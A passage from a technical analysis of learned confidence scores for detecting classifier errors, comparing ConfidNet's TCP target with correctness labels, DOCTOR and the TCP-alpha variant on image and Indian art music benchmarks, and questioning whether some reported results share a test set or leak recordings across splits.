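Fine-tuning doubles the computation, so it matters how much of the gain depends on it. Corbière measured AUPR-error before and after the second stage. In this table, MCP's five-run averages stand alongside for comparison:

| Classifier | MCP | Head on frozen encoder | After fine-tuning a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 47.25 | 58.42 | 59.72 |
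| MNIST, convolutional | 36.08 | 44.54 | 45.45 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 46.20 | 48.49 | 48.64 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 48.37 | 50.18 | 53.72 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.30 | 71.30 | 73.55 |

Corbière describes the head alone as a significant improvement over the baselines, and says that fine-tuning adds around 1–2% in every setting. The head's share of the full gain over MCP differs sharply between small and large networks. With the encoder frozen, the head provides about nine tenths of that gain on MNIST and SVHN, but only about a third on CIFAR-10.

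On CIFAR-100, the head on the frozen encoder scores 71.30%, the same as MCP, so the whole gain comes from fine-tuning. In 2019, Corbière and colleagues reported a small gain from the head alone, with 71.99% for MCP, 72.68% for the head and 73.68% after fine-tuning. More than half of the total gain still came from fine-tuning.

Without the second encoder, ConfidNet adds almost no computation and works well on the small digit classifiers. With VGG-16, most of the benefit requires the second encoder. A plausible explanation, which the experiments don't test directly, is that the penultimate features of VGG-16 have lost much of the information that would reveal an error, and that fine-tuning recovers some of it from the image.

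### A comparison with two classifiers

Anyone who can afford a second encoder could instead train a second classifier and average the probabilities of the two. Corbière compared this two-network ensemble, with MCP as its score, to ConfidNet on a single classifier. Each cell gives AUPR-error and then AUROC, in percent:

| Classifier | MCP, one network | MCP, two networks | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
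| MNIST, perceptron | 47.30 / 97.22 | 43.70 / 97.25 | 60.17 / 97.90 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 37.87 / 98.54 | 43.16 / 98.70 | 47.81 / 98.75 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 46.17 / 92.92 | 46.35 / 92.98 | 48.67 / 93.17 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 47.88 / 91.45 | 48.81 / 92.26 | 54.00 / 92.39 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.39 / 85.76 | 70.52 / 86.38 | 73.30 / 87.00 |

ConfidNet scores better in every comparison, so its advantage over MCP probably isn't just due to more computation. But AUPR-error exaggerates its lead, because averaging two networks usually reduces the number of errors, which tends to lower AUPR-error. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble has a lower AUPR-error than a single network but a higher AUROC, as expected from a more accurate classifier.

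AUROC is the fairer measure here. ConfidNet's AUROC is higher than the ensemble's by about 0.6 points on MNIST with the perceptron and on CIFAR-100, but by only 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on MNIST with the convolutional network. The last two differences are smaller than the spread across runs in the main results.

Corbière calls this an equal-capacity comparison, which is reasonable for VGG-16, where the encoder is by far the largest part of the network. The description may not hold for the MNIST perceptron, which has only about 80,000 weights. If the confidence head there had hidden layers of 400 units, as in the SVHN depth test, it would have had about 520,000 weights, over six times as many as the classifier. A second perceptron would have added far fewer weights, so some of ConfidNet's largest gain could come from the size of the head.

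## What does a network trained on this target learn?

When images with the same features belong to different classes, no single score can equal the TCP of all of them, so ConfidNet can at best output an average. A short calculation gives this average for an ideal network, which has unlimited training data and can fit any function of its input.

### The ideal output

Suppose 100 blurry photographs, 70 of cats and 30 of dogs, all produce the same features. The classifier gives each of them 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", so TCP is 0.9 for the cats and 0.1 for the dogs. ConfidNet must give all 100 the same score, and the score that minimizes mean squared error is the mean of the targets, which is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

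For the general case, let $q_k(x)$ be the real probability that an input $x$ belongs to class $k$, and $p_k(x)$ the classifier's softmax probability for that class. The classifier is fixed, so only the label is uncertain, and TCP equals $p_k(x)$ with probability $q_k(x)$. The expected squared error of a score $c$ is:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c - \mathrm{TCP})^2 \mid x\right] = \left(c - \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k(x)\, p_k(x)\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{TCP} \mid x)$$

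The variance doesn't depend on $c$, so the best score makes the first term zero:

$$c^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k(x)\, p_k(x)$$

This follows from the standard result that the mean minimises squared error, though Corbière and colleagues don't derive it when they introduce their loss. Strictly, $x$ is the confidence head's input. With a frozen encoder, that input is the classifier's features, and $q$ is the mix of classes among images that share them.

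The formula also gives the chance of being right for someone who guesses at random according to the softmax probabilities. In the example, this person would guess "cat" 90% of the time and be right 66% of the time. The classifier instead always predicts "cat" and is right 70% of the time.

A network trained on correctness labels would learn the 70%, because its ideal output is the mean label, which is the real probability of the predicted class, $q_{\hat{y}}(x)$. This is also true with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels.

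### The best possible ranking

The ideal score for ranking predictions is $q_{\hat{y}}$, the chance that the prediction is right. If a user accepts a prediction with a 60% chance of being right and rejects one with an 80% chance, swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors among accepted predictions without changing coverage. Accepting predictions from highest to lowest $q_{\hat{y}}$ therefore gives the fewest expected errors at any coverage.

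Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the optimal rule for any fixed classifier ranks inputs by conditional risk, the expected loss given the input. This holds whether the user caps the risk or sets a minimum coverage. When all mistakes have the same loss, the rule ranks inputs by $1 - q_{\hat{y}}$. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, derive the same ordering by treating error detection as a statistical test between right and wrong predictions.

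Franc and colleagues also prove that regressing the classifier's loss is Fisher consistent: with unlimited data, it recovers the correct ordering. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, regressing it is the same as training on correctness labels with the sign reversed. So in the ideal case, TCP can at best match correctness labels.

With limited data, TCP could still be the better target, as it was in Corbière and colleagues' experiments. Granese and colleagues doubt that training a detector on errors will work well, because a good classifier makes too few of them, so they build their score from the softmax probabilities alone.

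### When the classifier's probabilities are exact

Suppose that the softmax probabilities are exactly right, so $p_k = q_k$ for every class. MCP is then the real chance that the prediction is right, and no other score can rank better. The ideal TCP output becomes the sum of the squared probabilities:

$$c^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)^2$$

This can rank worse than MCP, as two predictions from a four-class classifier show:

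| Softmax probabilities | Chance of being right | MCP | Ideal TCP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 55% | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The second prediction is right more often, but the ideal TCP output ranks it lower. The sum of squares depends on the whole distribution, and it is higher for the first prediction because most of the probability outside the top class falls on a single other class. This would affect the accuracy of a classifier that drew its answer at random from the distribution, but not of one that always picks its top class.

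With more classes, the ranking can be even worse. If a classifier with a hundred classes gives one class a probability of 0.70 and splits the rest evenly among the others, the sum of squares is about 0.491. That is below the 0.50 of an even split between two classes, even though the prediction is right 70% of the time.

The sum of squares, $S$, is also the basis of DOCTOR, the error detector of Granese and colleagues. The main version of DOCTOR rejects a prediction if $(1-S)/S$ exceeds a threshold. This ratio falls as $S$ rises, so DOCTOR ranks predictions exactly as $S$ does. If the classifier's probabilities were exact, a perfectly trained ConfidNet would therefore produce the same ranking as DOCTOR, which needs only simple arithmetic on those probabilities and no further training.

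Granese and colleagues also prove limits on how far $S$ can be from the real chance of being right. Their limits include a term for the distance between $p$ and $q$. When the two are equal, this term disappears and leaves:

$$S \le q_{\hat{y}} \le \sqrt{S}$$

A prediction with $S = 0.50$ has between a 50% and a 71% chance of being right, and one with $S = 0.37$ has between a 37% and a 61% chance. These ranges overlap, so ranking by $S$ can put the two predictions in the wrong order. At $S = 0.90$, the range is only 90% to 95%, so serious misranking is limited to predictions where the classifier is unsure. With two classes, misranking can't happen because $S$ always increases with MCP.

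The two scores seem to perform about equally well on images. Granese and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the AUROCs differed by at most 0.2 points. On three text-review datasets, DOCTOR's AUROC was 0.7 to 2.3 points higher.

The lead on text is probably an artefact. Granese and colleagues also tested a second version of DOCTOR, based on $(1-\mathrm{MCP})/\mathrm{MCP}$, which ranks predictions exactly as MCP does and so should have the same AUROC. But they report 68.5% for it and 93.8% for MCP on CIFAR-10, and on all three text datasets its AUROC matches that of the main version of DOCTOR, not MCP. The differences must come from how they computed the AUROC, perhaps from the range of thresholds they tried.

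The exact case also weakens one of the arguments for TCP. Granese and colleagues point out that the sum of squares is closely related to the quadratic Rényi entropy, a variant of ordinary entropy. It therefore shares the weakness that Corbière criticises in entropy. If a right and a wrong prediction both split the probability 0.65 to 0.35, the sum of squares is 0.545 for both. Without the label, a network can tell them apart only if the image contains some further sign of the error.

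### When the classifier is overconfident

Real classifiers don't have exact probabilities, so a second network has something to correct. Consider two predictions from a two-class classifier:

| Softmax probabilities | Real probabilities | Chance of being right | MCP | Ideal TCP output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.50 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.90, 0.10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.74 |

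MCP ranks the first prediction higher, although it is no better than a coin flip. The ideal TCP output ranks them correctly because it depends on the real probabilities as well as the classifier's.

The correction is only partial, however. Suppose that one prediction has an MCP of 0.95 and is right 70% of the time, while another has an MCP of 0.60 and is right 90% of the time. The ideal TCP outputs are 0.68 and 0.58, so the less reliable prediction still ranks higher. With two classes, and writing $m$ for MCP, the ideal output is:

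$$c^*(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q_{\hat{y}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The ranking therefore depends on the product of two margins over 1/2, that of the MCP and that of the actual probability that the prediction is right. When two predictions have the same MCP, the ideal output is higher for the one more likely to be right. But it also ranks a prediction with a higher MCP above one with a lower MCP when both are right 80% of the time, even though they are equally reliable. An ideal ConfidNet's output is thus a compromise between MCP and the best possible score.

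Overconfidence alone doesn't make a better ranking possible. If predictions with a maximum class probability (MCP) of 0.99 are right 90% of the time and those with an MCP of 0.90 are right 70% of the time, the classifier is badly overconfident, but MCP still ranks the more accurate predictions higher. A learned score can improve the ranking only if the classifier is more overconfident on some images than on others and the network can identify those images from its input.

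How often it can do this has to be tested. Kalita and Singh ran into the same issue with their score based on small changes to the image. Among predictions with similar gaps between the top two logits, the size of the resulting change in the logits predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515, barely better than chance. It did help on images with added noise, where the classifier's confidence was misleading.

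Classifier cascades, in which a small model passes some inputs on to a larger one, have a similar limit. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies learned rules for when to pass an input on, trained on targets based on one-hot outcomes or probabilities. If the larger model's outputs are hard to predict from the input, a learned rule may end up equivalent to one based on the small model's confidence.

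Other evidence suggests that the softmax output already contains much of the available information. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many confidence scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers. Simple scores based on probabilities were best at detecting misclassifications for both. The small gains that Corbière and colleagues measured, 0.2 to 1.3 AUROC points, are consistent with this.

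### TCP as a scaled correctness label

With two classes, TCP is a simple function of MCP and the correctness label. Call the label $C$. TCP is $m$ if the prediction is right and $1-m$ if it is wrong, so:

$$\mathrm{TCP} = (1-m) + (2m-1)\,C$$

The factor $2m-1$ determines how much the label matters:

| MCP | TCP if right | TCP if wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
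| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

When the top two classes are nearly tied, the prediction is often about as likely to be wrong as right. The correctness label is still either 0 or 1, and a network with limited data may fit this noise. TCP varies much less, for example from 0.51 if the prediction is right to 0.49 if it is wrong. At an MCP of 0.99, TCP is almost identical to the correctness label.

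TCP damps the signal along with the noise, so the net effect is to change how much each image counts in training. To see this, write ConfidNet's score as $c = (1-m) + (2m-1)g$, where $g$ is the estimate of the chance of being right that the score implies. The squared error then becomes:

$$(c - \mathrm{TCP})^2 = (2m-1)^2\,(g - C)^2$$

Training on TCP is therefore equivalent to training on correctness labels with each image weighted by $(2m-1)^2$. The weight is 0.81 at an MCP of 0.95 and 0.04 at an MCP of 0.60, so the more confident prediction counts about 20 times as much. This emphasis seems sensible, because confident errors are the ones that MCP misses. But anyone training on correctness labels could add the same weights without TCP, since the MCP of every training image is known.

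With more than two classes, the damping depends on which class is correct. In the earlier near tie between cat (0.48) and dog (0.47), fox has the remaining 0.05. TCP is almost the same whether the animal is a cat or a dog, but it drops to 0.05 if the animal is a fox. TCP damps confusion between the top two classes when they are nearly tied, but it still gives a low target when the correct class got little probability.

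### Two explanations that pull apart

Corbière and colleagues use overconfidence to explain why the histograms of oracle TCP for right and wrong predictions barely overlap. They suggest that training on TCP worked better than training on correctness labels because TCP contains more detailed information than a binary label. Both explanations are reasonable, but the more one applies to a prediction, the less the other does.

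For any number of classes, TCP differs from the correctness label by at most $1-m$. If the prediction is right, TCP is $m$ and the label is 1, so the difference is exactly $1-m$. If it is wrong, the label is 0, and TCP is at most $1-m$. Averaging over the possible labels gives the same limit for the two ideal outputs:

$$\left|c^*(x) - q_{\hat{y}}(x)\right| \le 1 - m$$

At an MCP of 0.99, it therefore hardly matters which target an ideal network learns.

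This supports the first explanation. Correctness labels separate right predictions from wrong ones perfectly, by definition, and overconfidence pushes TCP towards those labels. But overconfidence also removes the finer detail that is supposed to make TCP a better target. If a classifier's MCP were almost 1 on every image, its histograms would barely overlap, and its TCP targets would contain almost no more detail than correctness labels.

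The published figures for CIFAR-10 give a rough estimate of how much TCP differs from the correctness label. The classifier was right about 91% of the time, and Corbière measured an average gap of 4.5 points between confidence and accuracy. If that gap is all overconfidence, the average MCP was about 95.5%, so TCP differed from the label by at most 0.045 on average. The same calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.11 for CIFAR-100. These figures are for test images, and the differences are probably smaller on training images, which the classifier was fitted to.

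Both explanations could still hold, for different images. The overlap could be small because a large majority of predictions are confident, while the detail comes from a minority that are unsure.

When the classifier is right, TCP equals MCP, which the classifier already computes from its features. When it is wrong, TCP also shows how close the correct class came to being predicted. With two classes, TCP on an error is always $1-m$, so it adds no information beyond MCP and the correctness label together. With more classes, it adds information only on the errors.

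MCP can still be useful as part of the target. Suppose a classifier gets 990 of 1,000 training images right. Correctness labels give all 990 the same target, so the network can learn to tell images apart only by contrasting those 990 with the ten errors. With TCP, the target for each correct prediction is its own MCP. The network can learn a decent score from these targets alone and then use the errors to improve it.

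This is probably the best version of the second explanation. In his thesis, Corbière suggests that TCP "regularizes the training" and that this matters most when errors are scarce. The regularisation would come mainly from pulling the network towards MCP. MCP is a safe starting point, but to improve on it the network still needs errors to learn from, and a classifier that has memorised its training images provides few.

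Corbière and colleagues compare this benefit to knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger network's probabilities instead of from hard labels. They cite Hinton and colleagues, who found that these "soft targets" help the small network learn. For example, the larger network might assign a photograph labelled "cat" probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.01 for fox. From these, the small network can also learn that the animal looks more like a dog than a fox.

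The analogy with distillation is fairly loose. In distillation, the small network is trained on a probability for every class, and these targets contain no label noise because they don't depend on the label. ConfidNet is trained on a single number that depends on the label. For the blurry photographs, distillation would give all 100 images the same target of 0.9 and 0.1, whereas TCP is 0.9 for some and 0.1 for others.

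Overconfidence is also a problem in distillation. When the larger network puts nearly all the probability on one class, its soft targets are hardly different from hard labels, so Hinton and colleagues raise the softmax temperature to bring out the differences between the other classes. Corbière and colleagues compute TCP without raising the temperature. If TCP is a good target because of its finer detail, softening an overconfident classifier's probabilities before computing TCP should make it a better one.

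## Is it a better target than a right-or-wrong label or a modified probability?

With unlimited data, correctness labels would give a ranking at least as good as TCP's, so any advantage of TCP must come from training on limited data. Corbière and colleagues compared the two targets in 2019 and found small differences. In August 2026, Singh and colleagues proposed a modified target called TCP-alpha and reported far larger differences on recordings of Indian classical music.

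### Correctness labels and other losses

Corbière and colleagues tried three alternatives to regressing TCP. The first is binary cross-entropy on correctness labels. If the head scores a prediction 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the prediction is right and 2.30 when it is wrong.

The second is focal loss, which multiplies this loss by a factor that shrinks as the head's score gets closer to the label. The factor is usually the squared distance from the label, so a score of 0.9 has a factor of 0.01 on a right prediction and 0.81 on a wrong one. Easy examples therefore have almost no effect on training. The third is a ranking loss, which compares the predictions in a training batch and penalises errors that score above right predictions.

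These are the AUPR-error values in percent, with MCP's score from the same 2019 experiments:

| Dataset | MCP | TCP, squared error | Labels, cross-entropy | Labels, focal loss | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 48.18 | 50.72 | 50.00 | 49.96 | 48.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.36 | 49.94 | 47.95 | 47.76 | 44.04 |

TCP has the highest score on both datasets, but correctness labels also beat MCP. Training on those labels with cross-entropy gives about 70% of ConfidNet's gain over MCP on SVHN and 57% on CIFAR-10. Most of the improvement in these two tests therefore comes from training a second network, whichever of the two targets it learns.

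The ranking loss is the closest of the four to what AUROC measures, yet it does slightly worse than MCP on both datasets. This may be because a batch with very few errors gives the loss few pairs to compare.

Corbière and colleagues also compared TCP with cross-entropy on CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the classifier labels every pixel. TCP scored 50.51%, cross-entropy 48.96% and MCP 48.53%, so here most of TCP's gain over MCP depended on the target.

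A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2019 paper by Corbière and colleagues objected that TCP's lead of 0–2% on three datasets was not statistically significant, even at p = 0.1. The reviewer didn't show a calculation, but a simple sign test supports the objection. If the two targets were equally good, TCP would still win on all three datasets one time in eight (p = 0.125). The reviewer later recommended acceptance and asked for the explanation of TCP's lead to be presented as a conjecture.

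The five-run results in the journal version give some idea of the noise. ConfidNet's AUPR-error varied by 1.08 points on SVHN, more than its 0.72-point lead over cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 it varied by 0.55 points, less than its 1.99-point lead. The CIFAR-10 lead is probably real and the SVHN lead could easily be chance, although Corbière and colleagues report only one figure for each loss, with no measure of spread.

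The comparison also changes both the target and the loss, because TCP is trained with squared error and the correctness labels with cross-entropy. Corbière and colleagues mention that squared error works with correctness labels too, but they don't include that option in their comparison. TCP's lead of one or two points could therefore come partly from the loss.

### The ratio of TCP to MCP

The variant that Corbière and colleagues call the normalised criterion divides TCP by MCP:

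$$\mathrm{TCP}^r = \frac{p_y}{p_{\hat{y}}}$$

Every right prediction has a ratio of exactly 1 and every error a ratio below 1, so their targets no longer overlap.

The drawback is that the target for an error can be arbitrarily close to 1. In the earlier near tie, the classifier gave 0.48 to cat and 0.47 to dog, and the animal was a dog. The ratio is 0.47/0.48, or about 0.98, so the target for this error is almost the same as for a confident right answer.

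An ideal network trained to predict the ratio of TCP to MCP would learn the ratio's average for each kind of prediction. Take two predictions from a two-class classifier whose probabilities are exactly right, one with an MCP of 0.51 and one with an MCP of 0.90. For the first, the ratio is 1 in 51% of cases and 0.96 in the other 49%, so the average is 0.98. For the second, it is 1 in 90% of cases and 0.11 in the rest, so the average is 0.91. The network would therefore rank a prediction that is right 51% of the time above one that is right 90% of the time. Regressing TCP doesn't have this problem with two classes, where the averages are 0.50 and 0.82.

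The ratio did better in practice than this suggests. It scored 48.78% on CIFAR-10, below TCP's 49.94%, but 51.35% on CamVid, above TCP's 50.51%. It beat cross-entropy on both datasets. A likely reason is that overconfident networks produce few near ties, so the flaw affects few predictions.

Corbière and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the number of errors. The ratio may be harder to learn on CIFAR-10 because all right predictions have the same target and there are few errors to contrast with them. CamVid has many errors because every pixel is a training example. This fits the idea that TCP's varied targets for right predictions help most when errors are scarce, but two datasets with one run each are weak evidence for it.

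### TCP-alpha and its ceiling

Singh and colleagues keep the target of 1 for right predictions and push the errors down. They add a penalty to the denominator of the ratio, which applies only when the prediction is wrong:

$$\mathrm{TCP}_\alpha = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y} = y \\[4pt] \dfrac{p_y}{p_{\hat{y}} + p_y + \alpha} & \text{if } \hat{y} \ne y \end{cases}$$

The constant $\alpha$ is zero or larger, and raising it lowers the target of every error. No error can reach $1/(2(1+\alpha))$. To see why, let $s = p_{\hat{y}} + p_y$ be the combined probability of the predicted and the correct class. The predicted class has the larger share, so $p_y < s/2$, which gives:

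$$\mathrm{TCP}_\alpha < \frac{s/2}{s + \alpha}$$

The right-hand side grows with $s$ (or stays constant if $\alpha = 0$), and $s$ can't exceed 1. Setting $s = 1$ gives the ceiling:

$$\mathrm{TCP}_\alpha < \frac{1}{2(1+\alpha)}$$

The target value for an error approaches its ceiling when two classes each have almost half of the probability. With $\alpha = 0$ that ceiling is 0.5, so the $p_y$ added to the denominator already separates errors from correct predictions.

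Singh and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $1/K$, which is 1/3 for the classifier of cats, dogs and foxes and gives a ceiling of 0.375. The near tie then has a target of 0.47/(0.48 + 0.47 + 0.33), or about 0.37. The table compares it with other predictions:

| Prediction | TCP | Ratio | TCP-alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie, wrong (0.48 against 0.47) | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Near tie, right (0.48 against 0.47) | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
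| Confident and wrong (0.95 against 0.03) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Confident and right (0.95) | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

*Explainable Deep Learning Analysis for Raga Identification in Indian Art Music* (Singh and Arora, 2024) gives a real example from the classifier used in the raga experiments. The classifier labelled an excerpt in the raga Bihag as Maru-Bihag, a related raga, with a probability of 0.71 for its answer and 0.26 for the correct one. With twelve ragas, a TCP of 0.26 is in the band where neither guarantee applies. The ratio is 0.37 and TCP-alpha is 0.25.

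Singh and colleagues present the guaranteed gap between errors and correct predictions as the main theoretical advantage of TCP-alpha. Neither TCP nor the ratio guarantees such a gap. But correctness labels have a gap of 1, the largest possible, for any number of classes, so the gap can't explain why TCP-alpha should be better than those labels.

TCP-alpha is close to a correctness label. Right predictions have the same target in both, but TCP-alpha gives errors a small positive target instead of 0, which shrinks toward 0 as $\alpha$ grows. Its ideal output exceeds the true chance of being right, $q_{\hat{y}}$, by less than $(1-q_{\hat{y}})/(2(1+\alpha))$. It therefore avoids the ratio's mistake in the two-class example, where its averages are 0.67 and 0.91 with $\alpha = 1/2$. But it also gives up some of TCP's possible benefit, since a near tie again gets a target of 1 or 0.37 depending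 on which class is correct.

### Identifying ragas

Singh and colleagues first tested TCP-alpha on raga identification. The corpus, which Singh and Arora assembled from the archives of India's public broadcaster, has 191 hours of concert recordings cut into 30-second excerpts. The classifier takes the strength of each pitch over time and chooses among the twelve most common ragas. Its macro-F1, the average across classes of a score that combines precision and recall, is 0.89.

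The confidence head has two layers and uses the classifier's frozen features, with no second encoder. Singh and colleagues trained it on three targets, TCP, the ratio and TCP-alpha, using two recipes for each. The plain recipe minimises the mean squared error, as in ConfidNet's first stage. The other recipe raises the share of misclassified examples in every batch.

The classifier makes about one error for every 8.1 right answers, so a random batch of 64 excerpts would have about seven errors. An enriched batch has 20. To supply them, training cycles through the errors in shuffled order, using each one nearly four times for every pass through the right answers. The recipe also gives excerpts more weight if their raga has fewer errors. In 2019, a NeurIPS reviewer of ConfidNet suggested something similar, a loss more sensitive to errors than to right answers.

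The comparison includes five scores that need no training. One is the energy score, which is computed from the sum of the exponentials of the logits and keeps information about their overall size that the softmax discards. AUPR-success is like AUPR-error but takes correct predictions as the positive class. All values are percentages, and "errors accepted" is the false-positive rate when 95% of correct predictions are accepted.

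| Score | Errors accepted | AUPR-error | AUROC | AUPR-success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 42.25 | 50.59 | 83.60 | 96.94 |
| Entropy | 41.00 | 53.70 | 84.49 | 97.10 |
| Gap between top two classes | 43.00 | 44.25 | 82.53 | 96.70 |
| Energy | 37.50 | 56.87 | 86.25 | 97.47 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 passes | 40.75 | 52.37 | 84.70 | 97.13 |
| Correctness labels, cross-entropy | 76.08 | 25.92 | 76.75 | 97.13 |
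| TCP, plain | 46.02 | 25.35 | 85.11 | 98.85 |
| Ratio, plain | 61.74 | 32.64 | 81.74 | 98.42 |
| TCP-alpha, plain | 53.68 | 74.30 | 91.26 | 98.89 |
| TCP, enriched | 12.24 | 83.13 | 97.37 | 99.76 |
| Ratio, enriched | 41.24 | 76.01 | 92.74 | 99.20 |
| TCP-alpha, enriched | 1.60 | 95.96 | 99.46 | 99.95 |

With plain regression, TCP's AUPR-error is half that of MCP. Enriched batches raise TCP's score by 58 points, and TCP-alpha adds another 13. An AUROC of 99.46% is unusually high for a small head on frozen features. Corbière and colleagues improved on MCP by at most 1.3 AUROC points on photographs, whereas the improvement here is almost 16.

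### How sensitive the result is to the recipe

Singh and colleagues varied the number of errors in each batch of 64, using TCP-alpha throughout:

| Errors in the batch | Errors accepted | AUPR-error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.36 | 91.09 | 95.08 |
| 15 | 10.62 | 97.41 | 97.50 |
| 20 | 1.60 | 95.96 | 99.46 |
| 25 | 7.53 | 89.21 | 98.14 |
| 30 | 7.63 | 82.19 | 98.25 |
| 40 | 10.17 | 73.69 | 97.31 |
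| 50 | 13.28 | 52.81 | 95.19 |

When the batch contains too many errors, the scores of correct predictions spread over the whole range and AUPR-error falls by almost half, while AUROC changes much less.

The first row is puzzling because a batch with ten errors has only three more than a random batch with seven, yet AUPR-error is 91.09%, compared with 74.30% for plain regression. The weights for each raga might explain the rest of the gain, but Singh and colleagues don't test them separately.

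A second puzzle is that duplicating the errors in the training set gave an AUPR-error of 29.91%. The paper attributes this to overfitting on a few repeated examples, but the enriched batches repeat the same errors too. The two methods should have roughly similar effects, yet their results differ by 66 points.

Other remedies for the imbalance also did worse than the enriched batches. Label distribution smoothing, which gives more weight to examples with rare target values, reached 85.70%, and a related method that smooths the features reached 65.92%. Focal loss on correctness labels reached 24.28%. Separate heads for each raga reached 51% at most, probably because each head had so few errors to learn from.

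The results for different values of $\alpha$, all with 20 errors per batch, are erratic:

| α | Ceiling for errors | Errors accepted | AUPR-error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 11.02 | 88.10 | 97.42 |
| 1/24 | 0.48 | 3.48 | 91.15 | 97.29 |
| 1/12 | 0.46 | 1.60 | 95.96 | 99.46 |
| 1/6 | 0.43 | 6.31 | 90.20 | 96.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 8.10 | 87.49 | 96.77 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 13.09 | 89.33 | 98.02 |
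| 5 | 0.08 | 8.38 | 90.40 | 96.71 |

Compared with $\alpha = 0$, Singh and colleagues' results show a lower AUPR-error at 0.5, more errors accepted by the head at 1, and a lower AUROC at four of the six positive values. This contradicts their claim that every positive $\alpha$ outperforms zero. Apart from the peak at 1/12, AUPR-error stays between 87% and 91% with no clear trend, so differences of a few points may be noise from training. There are no repeated runs to check this.

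The peak figures are the same ones reported in the main comparison, so they seem to have chosen the batch composition and $\alpha$ on the same data they used for the reported results. This tends to make the chosen setting look better than it would on new recordings.

### Do the scores share a test set?

The false-positive rates suggest that the scores were not all measured on the same test set. A false-positive rate is a whole number of cases divided by a total, which should be the same for every score on the same test set. All five training-free rates are multiples of 0.25%, which fits a total of 400. The three enriched rates can't come from 400 cases, but they match 17, 130 and 438 out of 1,062. Of the 12 other rates in the two tables above, 11 also fit a total of 1,062. The three plain-regression rates fit neither total, though they could be averages over several runs.

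The two precision-recall measures also suggest that the test sets differed. The plain ratio head has a lower AUROC and a lower AUPR-error than MCP, but a higher AUPR-success. Fewer errors in its test set could explain this, because a lower error rate reduces AUPR-error and raises AUPR-success even when the ranking is equally good.

In the study, plain TCP regression has an AUPR-error of 25.35%, against 50.59% for MCP. AUPR-error depends on the error rate, so the low figure may come partly from a test set with fewer errors, and it isn't good evidence that plain TCP regression does worse than MCP. On AUROC, which doesn't depend on the error rate, TCP is slightly ahead, at 85.11% to 83.60%. The energy score has a higher AUROC than both and needs no training.

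Singh and colleagues also report that rejecting the least confident 8% of predictions raises macro-F1 from 0.89 to about 0.98. If 11% of the predictions are wrong, even a perfect ranking would leave 3 errors among every 92 accepted predictions, an accuracy of 0.967. Macro-F1 can be higher than accuracy, so the result is possible, but it would be easier to explain if the classifier made fewer errors on the test set.

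### Can one recording fall on both sides of the split?

Excerpts from the same song can't appear in both the classifier's training and test sets, because Singh and Arora assigned whole songs to training, validation or test before cutting them into excerpts. Singh and colleagues don't say how they divided the data for the confidence head.

They do give the ratio of right answers to errors in the head's data, 8.1 to 1, which is an error rate of 11% and matches the classifier's score on songs it had not seen. A classifier normally makes fewer errors on its own training songs, so the head was probably trained on held-out songs. It is still unclear whether the excerpts used to train the head and those used to test it came from different songs.

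The average recording yields about 46 excerpts. If these were split at random, nearly every recording would have excerpts on both sides of the split. Excerpts from one concert share a singer, a raga and often the same source of confusion, so a head could learn which recordings the classifier gets wrong rather than how to recognize an error.

A leak of this kind would help explain the AUROC of 99.46%, which is surprisingly high for this task. Singh and Arora note that many excerpts come from slow openings with only a few long notes, which can sound much the same in different ragas. If two excerpts have nearly the same features and the classifier is right about only one of them, a head that uses those features can't reliably tell which one. This doesn't prove a leak, but the result needs a test on separate recordings before anyone relies on it.

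### Detecting ornaments

In the second task, the classifier labels each short frame of a singing recording by its ornament, such as a grace note, glide or oscillation. Kumar, Singh and Arora (2025) collected about four hours of singing by two experts for *Recognizing Ornaments in Vocal Indian Art Music with Active Annotation*, and Singh and colleagues used only the second singer's recordings. They kept the settings from the raga experiments, so they did not tune them on the data reported for this test.

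| Score | Errors accepted | AUPR-error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 68.66 | 43.34 | 77.14 |
| TCP | 33.46 | 76.62 | 92.31 |
| Ratio | 47.88 | 71.21 | 89.22 |
| TCP-alpha | 19.13 | 86.01 | 95.80 |
| Correctness labels, cross-entropy | 35.30 | 81.58 | 92.90 |
| Correctness labels, focal loss | 35.10 | 81.41 | 92.96 |

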